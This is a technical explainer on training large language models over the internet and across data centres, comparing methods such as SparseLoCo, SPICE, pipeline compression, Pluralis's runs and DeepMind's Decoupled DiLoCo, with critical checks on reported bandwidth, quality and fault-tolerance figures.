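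| SparseLoCo, *H* = 15, 3% of values | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |

SparseLoCo nearly matches data parallelism here while exchanging about a 900th of the data. This result holds only partly with more nodes and longer gaps between exchanges. With 32 nodes and 50 local steps, its best loss was 2.88, lower than DiLoCo's 2.93 but still 7 per cent above data parallelism's. With 16 nodes and a 2-billion-parameter model, its loss was within 1 per cent of data parallelism's.

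Covenant AI, the company where Sarfi works, used SparseLoCo for Covenant-72B. Each node divided its update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent the 64 largest in each block. A value took 2 bits, and its position within the block took 12, because 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. The saving per block is therefore

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times (12+2)} = \frac{131{,}072}{896} \approx 146$$

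Positions take up six-sevenths of the message. A more efficient code could in theory store each position in about 7.4 bits and raise the compression ratio to almost 220, but *Covenant-72B* reports that such codes took too long to run.

Covenant-72B sent 64 of every 4,096 values, or 1.6 per cent, a smaller share than worked best in small-scale tests. In those tests, with 16 nodes and *H* = 50, the 512-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.92 when nodes sent 1.6 per cent and 2.80 when they sent 12.5 per cent. With *H* = 15, the gap between 1.6 per cent and the best setting was only 0.02. Covenant-72B used up to 20 nodes and an *H* of 30, which is between those two values, so it probably gave up a little quality for smaller messages.

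### How long a round takes

The two runs report very different waits between rounds of computing.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Local steps per round | 100 | 30 |
| Computing | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Synchronising | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Utilisation | 82% | 94.5% |

Sources differ on how long INTELLECT-1's exchanges took. Jaghouar and colleagues report 1 to 7 minutes, with utilisation of 83 per cent across continents and 96 per cent when all nodes were in the United States. *Covenant-72B* gives an average of 8.3 minutes at the run's peak of 14 nodes. All these figures are plausible. Each node had to send about 150 gigabits per exchange, which takes 37 seconds at 4 Gbps and 5 minutes at 500 Mbps, the fastest and slowest links that Jaghouar and colleagues describe.

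The Covenant-72B figures are inconsistent as printed. *Covenant-72B* reports that the exchange takes 70 seconds for nodes limited to 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. At 14 bits for one value in every 64, an update for 72 billion parameters is nearly 16 gigabits. Uploading it takes 2 minutes 23 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange. Each node must then download the updates of up to 19 others, about 300 gigabits, which takes 10 minutes. With those waits, utilisation would be about 62 per cent.

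Sarfi and colleagues also report 70 seconds and give the same two speeds, again in megabits, as the most that a test node reached. Overlap between sending and computing could explain the short wait, but neither paper mentions any. *Covenant-72B* treats computing and communication as separate phases, and the only overlap it describes is between network traffic and moving data inside a node. An earlier run with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 nodes has the same problem. Sarfi and colleagues report a 12-second exchange for that run, but if it compressed its updates in the same way, uploading alone would have taken 16 seconds and downloading another 49.

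A mix-up between megabits and megabytes would explain both cases. At 110 and 500 megabytes per second, the 72-billion-parameter exchange needs about 18 seconds to upload and 75 to download, and the 8-billion-parameter exchange needs about 8 seconds in all, which is close to the reported times. This is a guess, but if it is right, the nodes had links of roughly 1 Gbps up and 4 Gbps down. Those speeds are normal for the rented servers the participants used, each with eight data-centre chips, but far beyond most home connections. The 94.5 per cent would then be a fair measure of the run, but not of what SparseLoCo achieves on a 110-megabit line.

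### Exchanging with a few neighbours

Downloading takes much longer than uploading in Covenant-72B because each node needs every other node's update. Dense updates avoid this because nodes can sum them around a ring, which keeps each node's traffic about the same however many join. Sparse updates are harder to sum compactly because each node picks different positions, so the combined message grows with almost every node it passes. With 20 nodes, each Covenant-72B node downloaded about twice as much per round as an INTELLECT-1 node but uploaded a tenth as much.

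Nodes can download less by exchanging with only a few others in each round, which researchers call gossip. Their copies of the model then never match exactly, and information has to spread from neighbour to neighbour. In a fixed ring, the number of rounds needed to even out the differences grows with the square of the number of nodes. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) avoids this by giving each node one or two new random partners every round. On average, the differences then shrink at a rate that barely depends on the number of nodes. The method applies outer momentum to the gap between a node's own parameters and its partners', and the paper reports results close to DiLoCo's with 30 local steps. When every node exchanges with every other, the method is the same as DiLoCo.

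A gossiping node still sends its whole model to each partner. It cannot simply send its largest changes, because its partners started from different parameters. Suppose one node moves a parameter from 5 to 4 while its partner's copy stands at 7. Applying the change of −1 would take the partner to 6, with no indication that the first node's value is now 4. In SPICE, a method from Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026), nodes send the new value itself, 4 in this example, for the parameters with the largest accumulated changes, after adjusting it for changes not sent earlier. The partner averages each value it receives with its own and keeps its own value for any parameter it doesn't receive.

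One study trained a 134-million-parameter model while simulating up to 128 nodes. Data parallelism reached a loss of 3.17. The other methods exchanged data after every step.

| Method | 8 nodes | 32 nodes | 128 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model to two random partners | 3.19 | 3.24 | 3.37 |
| SparseLoCo without its local steps | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.42 |
| SPICE | 3.19 | 3.20 | 3.23 |

SPICE's loss rises by only 1.3 per cent as the number of nodes grows 16-fold, one of the more encouraging results for large networks. But each node sends about 3 per cent of its values to half of all the other nodes, so traffic grows with the size of the network. With 8 nodes, each sends values equal to an eighth of the model at each step. With 128, each sends two models' worth, as much as the dense method with two partners, plus the positions of those values. At that size SPICE still improves quality but no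 longer saves data.

Cagnasso and colleagues also measured training speed on eight graphics cards in one machine, capping the bandwidth between them. SPICE ran almost as fast at 1 Gbps as at 10 Gbps, while data parallelism slowed down. In the time data parallelism took to finish its run at 1 Gbps, SPICE reached a 6 per cent lower loss. The test did not include the latency that real distances would add to the exchange at every step. For a 72-billion-parameter model with 16-bit values, each node would have to send each partner about 63 gigabits per step. As tested, SPICE therefore suits sites with good links, and volunteers would need to combine it with local steps.

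### What these savings mean for a home connection

Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with plain data parallelism over 60 Mbps uploads would take about 5,000 years of communication. With Covenant-72B's settings, each update would shrink to 147 gigabits, which takes 41 minutes to upload, and the run would need 7,800 exchanges instead of 235,000. With 20 nodes, each downloading at 500 Mbps, fetching the other 19 updates would add 93 minutes per exchange. Communication would then take about two years in total, assuming the model learned as much from each token as it would in a data centre.

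Two years is still too long for a competitive model, but developers could shorten it with more local steps or a more efficient encoding of positions. Memory is a harder obstacle for volunteers. Every method above gives each node a full copy of the model, and at 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 671 billion parameters needs almost 11 terabytes during training. That would fill the memory of more than 130 H100s, not counting the memory needed to process text.

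## How can a model too large for one machine be trained over the internet?

In data parallelism, every node must hold the whole model, so the organisers can train only a model that fits on the smallest node they admit. At 16 bytes per parameter, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can train about 1.5 billion parameters and an H100 about 5 billion. Covenant-72B would need more than a terabyte per node. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which qualified for the run, costs about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, a report from Macrocosmos, a start-up that builds a rival system. Cruz concludes that almost nobody can join such a run, even if the rules let anyone in.

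Pipeline parallelism removes this cap because each node holds only its own layers. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, points out that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits. Training that layer takes about eight times as much memory, which still fits on a 24-gigabyte card, so 80 such cards could hold all 80 layers.

Splitting a model's layers across machines requires them to exchange data for every microbatch. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, each on its own node. With 32-bit activations and 100 Mbps links, sending the data for one forward pass of 4,096 tokens takes almost 3 minutes in total, compared with 0.18 seconds over a data centre's network.

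### The square-cube law

As a model gets wider, its computation grows faster than its pipeline traffic. The width, *d*, is how many numbers represent each token between layers. A layer consists mostly of matrices whose sides are proportional to *d*, and it has about 12*d*² parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token,

$$\text{FLOP per token} \approx 72\,d^2, \qquad \text{numbers uploaded per token} = 2d$$

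The 2*d* applies to a node in the middle of the pipeline, which sends *d* activations forward and later *d* gradient values back. Doubling the width doubles the traffic and quadruples the computation, so the chip computes for twice as long per number sent. The table shows this for a node that holds one layer, sends 16-bit numbers and computes at 10 trillion FLOP per second, a plausible rate for a gaming card.

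| | Width 4,096 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the layer | 201 million | 805 million |
| FLOP per token | 1.2 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Numbers uploaded per token | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Tokens per second | 8,300 | 2,070 |
| Upload speed needed | 1,090 Mbps | 540 Mbps |

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues named this the square-cube law in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023). In their version the number of tokens grows with the width, so traffic grows with the square of the width and computation with the cube, but the ratio of computation to traffic is the same. They measured the effect by placing single layers on separate servers with 500 Mbps links. The chips were busy 32 per cent of the time at a width of 4,096 and 82 per cent at 12,288, the width of GPT-3. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds the figures fell to 15 and 60 per cent, so latency also slowed the wider layers proportionally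 less.

Data parallelism does not benefit in this way, because the gradient grows with *d*², as the computation does. Memory limits how far volunteers can benefit from the law. At 16 bytes per parameter, a layer of width 8,192 needs 13 gigabytes and one of width 16,384 needs 52, which is more than a 24-gigabyte card can hold. Avraham and colleagues ease this limit in Agora by keeping the optimiser's running averages in the computer's ordinary memory.

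### SWARM

Ryabinin and colleagues built a training system, SWARM, around the law. Several nodes hold the same layers and form a group that handles one stage of the pipeline. Each microbatch goes to any available node in the next group, with faster nodes getting more of the work. Because there is no fixed chain of nodes, one node leaving does not break the pipeline. Nodes in a group average their gradients with each other, and nodes move from idle stages to overloaded ones.

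A test of SWARM ran for about four weeks on 400 cheap T4 chips that the cloud provider could take back at any moment. The model's error fell much as it did in a data-parallel run on 128 far more powerful A100s. However, the test model suited the method unusually well. It had about a billion parameters in three stages, and each stage applied the same layer 16 times, so the chips had to pass data between stages only once every 16 layers. With activations rounded to 8 bits, this pipeline ran at 92 per cent of the speed it would have reached on a perfect network, while a pipeline of ordinary layers reached 46 per cent. Even with the repeated layers, keeping a T4 fully busy took 318 Mbps of upload, about five times what a typical home connection offers.

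### Sending 40 numbers instead of 4,096

Training over home connections requires much smaller activations, but the methods used to shrink gradients don't work well on activations. When data-parallel nodes each distort their gradients slightly, averaging partly cancels the errors. In a pipeline, each layer computes with the distorted activations it receives and adds its own error, so the total error can grow exponentially with depth. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) tried sending only the largest values, rounding, and low-rank approximation on an eight-layer model. None of these methods trained the model successfully as compression approached 100-fold.

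Their own method, which their company, Pluralis Research, also calls Protocol Models, changes the model so that its activations are easy to compress. A token starts as a list of *d* numbers, its embedding, and each layer adds something to that list. The last matrix in each part of a layer determines the directions in which it can add. Ramasinghe and colleagues force all these matrices to share the same 40 directions out of 4,096. Everything the layers have added then lies in those 40 directions, so 40 numbers describe it completely. With *x* as the activations, *e* as the fixed part of the embedding and *U* as a matrix holding the shared directions, the sender computes *z* and the receiver recovers *x*:

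$$z = (x - e)\,U, \qquad x = z\,U^{\top} + e$$

Every node stores *U* and the table of embeddings, and knows which tokens it is processing, so only *z* has to travel.

Suppose the width is 3, the embedding is (1, 2, 3) and the layers can add only multiples of (0.6, 0, 0.8). If they have added 10 times that vector, the activations are (7, 2, 11). The sender transmits the number 10, and the receiver rebuilds all three values exactly. The backward pass uses the same direction, because gradient components in other directions could not change what the earlier layers add.

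The 34-megabyte message from the earlier example shrinks to a third of a megabyte, which takes 0.04 seconds to send at 60 Mbps instead of 4.5. A latency of 0.1 seconds then matters more than bandwidth.

The researchers call the compression lossless, which is true of the transmission, but the model's layers can now add along only 40 directions. Only experiments can show whether that restriction hurts quality. Ramasinghe and colleagues expected little harm because the same matrices drift towards a few dominant directions in ordinary training. They also let the shared directions shift slightly every 500 steps. The results support this expectation at modest scale. A 640-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.53, against 12.61 for the uncompressed version.

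A larger test spread an 8-billion-parameter model over 64 low-end data-centre chips in four regions, with links as slow as 60 Mbps. The compressed version trained as fast as the same pipeline inside one region, whereas the uncompressed version was 13 times slower. The single-region pipeline used links of 16 to 27 Gbps, so the test does not show that the method keeps up with a purpose-built cluster.

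The restriction also complicates the training software. AdamW scales each number separately, which pushes the matrices out of the shared directions, so Ramasinghe and colleagues had to modify the optimiser. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) calls such constraints intrusive and argues that a model could learn a compact form for its activations during normal training. Snewin describes a related problem at Pluralis, where engineers rearranged the layers to cope with sudden jumps in error. The compression was then no longer lossless, and they had to freeze some of the model's scaling parameters to make it lossless again.

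### Pluralis's public runs

In September 2025 Pluralis opened a training run called Node0 to the public. In just over three weeks, 303 participants, many with internet connections slower than 100 Mbps, used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens. The loss fell to 2.75 and, according to Snewin, tracked that of a centralised run. But the model was trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual 20, so the run gives little evidence about fully trained models.

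In Node0, nodes holding the same layers compressed their gradients 64-fold and tried to average them at every step, but some managed this with only a tenth of their peers. Failures were so common that the engineers let training continue with mismatched copies and averaged a small share of the weights every five steps to bring the copies closer together. Node0 checked only that participants ran the official code. Catching a node that sends false activations requires checking the results themselves, as *SENTINEL* (2026) does stage by stage.

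Snewin gives no speed for the run, but 36 billion tokens in three weeks is just under 20,000 per second. Pluralis uses a data-centre benchmark of 6.74 tokens per second for each trillion FLOP per second of a chip's rated speed. At that rate, one H100 would process about 6,700 tokens per second, so Node0 ran at roughly the speed of three H100s. The 1,700 cards were probably never all online together, but the gap between 1,700 cards and three H100s is still large.

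The Agora run of May 2026, Pluralis-8B, went much better. Avraham and colleagues report that it trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens at about 170,000 tokens per second, with a final loss close to that of a centralised run. Per unit of rated chip speed, it processed 63 per cent as many tokens as the H100 benchmark. Latency and the type of graphics card limited its speed, but bandwidth above the minimum required to join made no difference.

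At one point in the run, Pluralis's live dashboard showed 61 nodes, with Pluralis supplying 92 per cent of the computing power and volunteers 8 per cent. The volunteers' share was about 2,300 trillion FLOP per second, the rated speed of two or three H100s. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages on its own cloud machines and allowed volunteers to join only the middle ones. Pluralis-8B shows that a compressed pipeline can train a model properly over internet links, but it is weaker evidence that volunteers can supply the computing power for one.

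In Pluralis-8B, each stage sent its activations back to a coordinating program, called a trainer, which added a round trip per stage. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026 that tested direct routing between nodes. The run covered 62.4 billion tokens, again about 5 per parameter.

### Orion-100B

Macrocosmos has tried the largest pipeline of this kind, Orion-100B. According to Cruz, it had 100 billion parameters in 16 stages, with three copies of each stage. Each of the 48 nodes was a single rented A100 chip. The nodes were in five data centres in the United States, with median speeds of 856 Mbps for uploads and 1,322 Mbps for downloads. The company's compression method cut each message from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes.

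The company reports about 9,000 tokens per second, 65 per cent of the speed it estimates for the same chips in one place. The chips achieved 30.8 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed. The copies of each stage synchronised after about 10 local steps. The nodes spent 82 per cent of the run training and the rest synchronising.

Orion-100B ran for about two days and 1.1 billion tokens before Macrocosmos stopped it to save money. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model that size would need 2 trillion tokens, which would take seven years at that speed, even if training never paused to synchronise. Cruz reports stable training and consistent copies but no benchmark scores, and calls the run a test of the system. The run used identical, reliable, rented machines, so it doesn't show how well a pipeline this large would run on volunteers' machines.

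Cruz also compares the cost of joining, which is about $20 an hour for 16 A100s holding one full copy of the model and $50 an hour for a Covenant-72B node of eight B200s. By Nvidia's ratings, the eight B200s do more than three times as much arithmetic per second, so each unit of computation costs more on the A100s.

### Sharing out the experts

A mixture-of-experts model is another way to save memory, because each token uses only a few of the experts. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPES, a method in which each node trains the shared parts of the model and its own small set of experts. After about 50 local steps, the nodes average the shared parts and copy each other's experts.

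Every SPES node still stores the whole model, but it saves memory by keeping no gradients or optimiser averages for the experts it does not train. These make up three-quarters of the memory a trained parameter occupies. For a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 nodes, memory per node fell from 55 to 35 gigabytes, enough to fit on a 48-gigabyte card. The saving can never exceed fourfold, however many nodes join, whereas a pipeline's memory per node keeps shrinking as stages are added. Total traffic fell by a third. Nodes upload only what they trained but must still download the experts that other nodes trained.

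The drawback is that each token updates only the experts its node is training. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues blend similar experts early in the run, which raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 49.0 to 51.0. Ordinary training on the same 50 billion tokens scored 50.0. The paper describes the 2-billion-parameter run as training over the internet, but its nodes had 17 Gbps Ethernet, almost 300 times the speed of a typical home upload.

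### Can a participant extract the whole model?

A node in a pipeline holds only its own layers, so no ordinary contributor to a run like Pluralis-8B has a usable copy of the model. Pluralis wants to prevent contributors from getting one, so that they can share the income from selling access. But an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected all the layers.

To prevent this, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, keep changing the weights so that pieces from different times do not fit together. At each boundary between stages, the nodes regularly generate a random invertible matrix *T*. One node multiplies it into its last matrix, *V*, and its neighbour multiplies the inverse into its first matrix, *W*:

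$$V \leftarrow V\,T, \qquad W \leftarrow T^{-1}\,W$$

The product *VW* stays the same, so the model's outputs don't change. For example, suppose two stages multiply their inputs by 6 and 5, for a combined factor of 30. A transform of 2 changes the factors to 12 and 2.5, and a later transform of 3 changes those to 36 and about 0.83. Each pair still multiplies to 30, but an attacker who combines the 12 from the first transform with the 0.83 from the second gets 10.

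Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such transforms to two small language models and found almost no change in their predictions. A model stitched together from layers taken at different times performed as badly as an untrained one. Retraining it to a reasonable quality took at least 60 per cent of the compute needed to train one from scratch. The transforms added only 1.6 per cent to training time.

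These results support a weaker claim than "unextractable". An attacker who collects all the pieces still saves up to 40 per cent of the training compute, which might interest a rival company even if a group of volunteers could not supply the remaining 60 per cent. The largest model tested had about 1.5 billion parameters, all the experiments ran on one machine, and only the designers attacked the system. Long and colleagues also note that an attacker who sees the activations for the same input at both times may be able to calculate the missing transform directly, though they consider this impractical and easy to block.

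The defence also relies on the attacker controlling only a tiny share of the nodes. Pieces collected at the same moment fit together despite the transforms, so an attacker with enough machines could collect them all at once instead of waiting. Ten machines assigned at random to a seven-stage pipeline would cover every stage about one time in ten, and the attacker could rejoin and try again. A hundred-stage pipeline would be much harder to capture this way.

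Pluralis-8B had seven stages, and contributors could not join the first or last. Pluralis itself had nodes in every stage, and those nodes regularly saved the weights to cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues' claim that no single party ever held the full weights is therefore true of contributors but hardly of the company. Pluralis also could not simply add the transforms to the same set-up, because Long and colleagues trained with Muon, an optimiser whose steps are unaffected by rotating the weights, while Pluralis-8B used AdamW, whose steps are affected.

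If the method did work as intended, it would keep the weights from safety researchers as well as thieves. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect the weights or disable the model, and that this could help people who want to run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They propose that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and publish the results. Outside testers would then have to rely on the model's answers and whatever the participants chose to record.

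## What happens when machines are slow, unequal or fail?

Adding computing time to communication time, as the simple cost model does, treats every node as equally fast and always working. Real nodes differ, and under plain data parallelism or ordinary DiLoCo they cannot combine their results until the last one has finished. The computing time in a round is therefore that of the slowest node:

$$T_{\text{round}} = \max(T_1, \dots, T_K) + \frac{D}{B} + L$$

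Suppose seven nodes need 20 seconds each for a step and an eighth needs 24. The other seven must wait for it, so every step lasts 24 seconds and the chips compute for only 85 per cent of the time. The run would go faster without the slow node, because seven nodes taking 20 seconds a step process more text per second than eight taking 24. Brief random delays can also hold up many steps. If each of 100 nodes has an independent 1 per cent chance of a delay in any step, at least one node is late in 63 per cent of steps.

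Some slow nodes, or stragglers, are faulty machines that keep working at reduced speed. *MCCL* (2026) cites an average duration of 72 minutes for such faults when network congestion causes them. They are hard to trace because one slow chip holds up all the others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's software finds the slow chip by looking for the shortest communication times. The chip that reaches an exchange last spends the least time in it, since the others are already waiting.

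### How often something breaks

A failed chip is worse than a slow one, because the other chips wait for a result that never comes. The usual remedy is to restart the whole run from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the optimiser's state. The more chips a run has, the more often this happens:

$$\text{time between failures in the run} = \frac{\text{time between failures of one chip}}{\text{number of chips}}$$

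If each chip fails once a year, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Google DeepMind uses this failure rate in the simulations described below and calls it aggressive. Meta's experience suggests a lower rate. Its Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions in 54 days, 78 per cent of them from hardware, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

| | Chips | Time between failures | Implied time per chip |
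|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 years |
| Meta's estimate for a larger run | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 years |
| DeepMind's simulation | 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 1 year |

Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory. Many failures do no lasting damage. Restarting on the same hardware fixed 23 per cent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73 per cent in a separate study of 256 chips.

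A machine can also produce wrong numbers without reporting a fault. In a Meta job on 32,000 chips, corrupted numbers caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, sometimes after days of work. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. To find such servers, Meta runs the same training job several times with all randomness switched off and looks for a machine whose model comes out different.

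### Restarting one group instead of the whole run

With 32,000 chips, Meta still spent 95 to 97 per cent of the time training. At 100,000, Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a full restart takes up to 10 of the 18 minutes between failures, which leaves 44 per cent of the time for training. Part of the delay is reopening the connections between chips, which takes 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The estimate excludes time spent repeating steps done since the last checkpoint.

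Meta divides the run into 10 to 20 groups of several thousand chips, each holding the whole model, and restarts only the group that fails. The groups still exchange gradients at every step. If one group stops responding for 60 seconds, the others drop it from the exchange and continue. Once rebuilt, the group copies the current model from a healthy group while the others train, then contributes a gradient of zeros at the end of that step. The zeros don't change the total, and the returning group applies the same update as the others to the same parameters, so it ends the step with an identical model.

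In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall per failure from 10 minutes to 3. Salpekar and colleagues put the share of useful time at 80 per cent. They tested model quality on only 256 chips and found no significant loss. The healthy groups still move in lock-step, though, so one slow group delays them all.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in April 2026, also removes the lock-step between nodes. As in DiLoCo, nodes train alone for many steps between exchanges. Decoupled DiLoCo adds a central program, the synchroniser, which holds the shared model and does not have to wait for every node. It divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one per step, so each fragment is synchronised every 24 steps.

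1. Each node, which the paper calls a learner, trains on its own data without waiting for the others. After every step it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits for reports from a minimum number of nodes, the quorum. In most of the tests the quorum is one.
3. It then allows a little more time for other nodes to report. This is the grace window.
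4. It collects the fragment from the nodes that have reported, works out how far each has moved from the last shared version, and takes a weighted average of these changes.
5. It applies the outer optimiser and sends out the new fragment. Each node overwrites its own copy and continues training.

Federated learning has a similar practice, in which the coordinator invites more phones than it needs because some will drop out.

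The weight of each node depends on how much text it has processed and how large its batches were:

$$w = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

Suppose node A takes 24 steps of 1 million tokens, while node B, which has lost half its chips, takes 24 steps of half a million. Each node's weight is its total tokens times its tokens per step, both in millions, so A's weight is 24 × 1 = 24 and B's is 12 × 0.5 = 6. A gets four times B's weight for processing twice the text because gradients from larger batches are less noisy. Node C has slow chips and takes only 12 steps of 1 million tokens, so its weight is 12 × 1 = 12.

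The grace window uses time in which the nodes are computing anyway. An exchange may overlap with two training steps, so the spare time is

$$\text{slack} = 2 \times T_{\text{step}} - (T_{\text{quorum}} + T_{\text{sync}})$$

where the last two terms are the time to reach the quorum and the time to synchronise the fragment. With steps of 10 seconds, a quorum after 3 seconds and a synchronisation of 9, the slack is 8 seconds. The synchroniser waits for only part of it, as a safety margin.

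The averaging must also work when the number of nodes changes. Updates from different nodes point in nearly unrelated directions, so they partly cancel. For example, two updates of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71, and the average gets shorter as more nodes join. The synchroniser therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, then combines them. With 16 nodes, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5.

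A node that stops briefly resumes from its old copy and catches up as new fragments arrive. The synchroniser runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. It relies on token counts reported by the nodes, and with a quorum of one, a single node can determine a fragment. Neither matters much when one company owns all the machines, but in an open run a dishonest participant could gain influence by exaggerating how much text their node had processed.

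### Goodput under simulated failures

Goodput is the share of allocated computing time spent on useful training steps. Douillard, Rush and colleagues calculated it with a simulator, assuming one failure per chip per year. In the table, plain data parallelism stops when any chip fails, while the elastic version pauses briefly, drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest.

| Chips | Plain data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | Decoupled, 8 nodes | Decoupled, 16 nodes |
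|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Douillard's announcement compares goodput of 88 per cent with 27, but the elastic version's 58 is the fairer baseline, since Google already uses elastic training. The advantage comes from containing each failure within one node. When eight nodes share 1.2 million chips, each has 150,000 and loses time only to its own failures, so their goodput equals that of a single elastic run on 150,000 chips.

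Two of the simulator's assumptions may bias its figures in opposite directions. Its failure rate is several times higher than Meta's, which exaggerates the losses of every method. But it assumes that a run reconfigures itself in tens of seconds, while Meta's full restarts took up to 10 minutes. Slower recovery would hurt a single large run most.

### What happens to model quality

The quality tests used real models but again simulated the failures. The team trained on a few thousand chips at most, and whenever a simulated chip failed, they reduced the batch by the same proportion that a much larger run would have lost. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, with failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips, scored 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on image benchmarks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic data parallelism.

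The team also compared the methods at three sizes without failures, with eight nodes and fewer tokens.

| Parameters | Text: data parallel | Text: decoupled | Images: data parallel | Images: decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Text scores are within a point of those for data parallelism. Image scores are slightly lower at every size, though longer training seems to close the gap. With 1.3 trillion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 52.1 on images, against 50.6 for data parallelism. After fine-tuning, the 5-billion-parameter model trained with simulated failures scored 3 points lower than the data-parallel one on a knowledge test and 5 points higher on a mathematics test. These tests support parity with data parallelism up to 9 billion parameters, but models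 that would need a million chips are far larger.

### Bandwidth, and a run across four regions

DeepMind's most striking bandwidth comparison, 0.84 Gbps against 198 Gbps for data parallelism, also comes from a simulation. It assumes a 5-billion-parameter model trained in eight data centres, with one-second steps and chips that compute 95 per cent of the time. Much of the saving comes from sending only one of 24 fragments at each step, and rounding updates to 4 bits instead of 16 reduces bandwidth by a further factor of four. With five-second steps, the requirements fall to 0.17 and 40 Gbps.

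The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight real nodes in four regions of the United States. The links between them ran at 2 to 5 Gbps, according to Douillard. At 16 bits per number, one fragment is about 8 gigabits and takes 4 seconds to send at 2 Gbps. A full gradient would take 96 seconds. The run was about as fast as one with all its nodes in a single data centre, because each exchange took no longer than a computing step.

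Douillard reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation over the same links. The paper gives a figure of more than 10 to 20 times and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a large data-parallel run would reserve far more bandwidth. The result is better evidence that a company can use spare chips in several regions without building a new network than it is of the size of the speedup.

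### The price of not waiting

A quorum of one keeps every chip busy, but the model can learn less from the same work. To test this, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight nodes, four with one generation of Google's TPU chips and four with another. The slowest node was 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the team added 10 per cent variation in speed.

| | Wait for all 8 nodes | Wait for 1 node | Wait for 1 node, plus grace window |
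|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Text score | 54.4 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Image score | 37.6 | 25.7 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the synchroniser usually merged the work of only one node at a time. The new fragment then overwrote the other nodes' copies, including whatever they had learned since the previous merge. The overwritten steps still count towards goodput because the chips were computing, so goodput can be 100 per cent while the run discards much of its work.

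The grace window restored the quality of the fully synchronous run without making the chips wait. The slightly higher text score with the window is probably noise, since dividing the model into fragments differently moved that score by a similar amount. The drop without the window is too large to explain this way, especially on images.

Companies may also want to combine clusters that differ in more than their chips. In November 2026, Core Automation, a laboratory led by Jerry Tworek (The Decoder, *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*), carried out a training run on two unlike clusters about 9,000 miles apart, joined by a 25 Gbps link. Light needs at least 72 milliseconds to cover that distance through fibre, which is negligible if the clusters exchange updates only every few minutes. Bandwidth is the tighter limit, since the 16-gigabyte gradient of an 8-billion-parameter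 model takes about 5 seconds to send at 25 Gbps. With only two sites, losing one removes a large part of the computing power, even if the other keeps training.

### Borrowing idle chips

If nodes can leave without stopping the run, they can also join for just a few hours, such as at night when other work is light. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated this with four permanent nodes and up to twelve temporary ones, which were available for half of the run's total computation. Every run did the same amount of work, and the table shows each run's duration relative to using the permanent nodes alone.

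| Extra computing power while available | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| +25% | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| +50% | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| +100% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| +300% | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Adding a little extra compute made data parallelism slower, because the whole run had to stop while each new machine received the model, and the gradients then had to travel over slower links. The text scores of the two methods stayed within about a point of each other.

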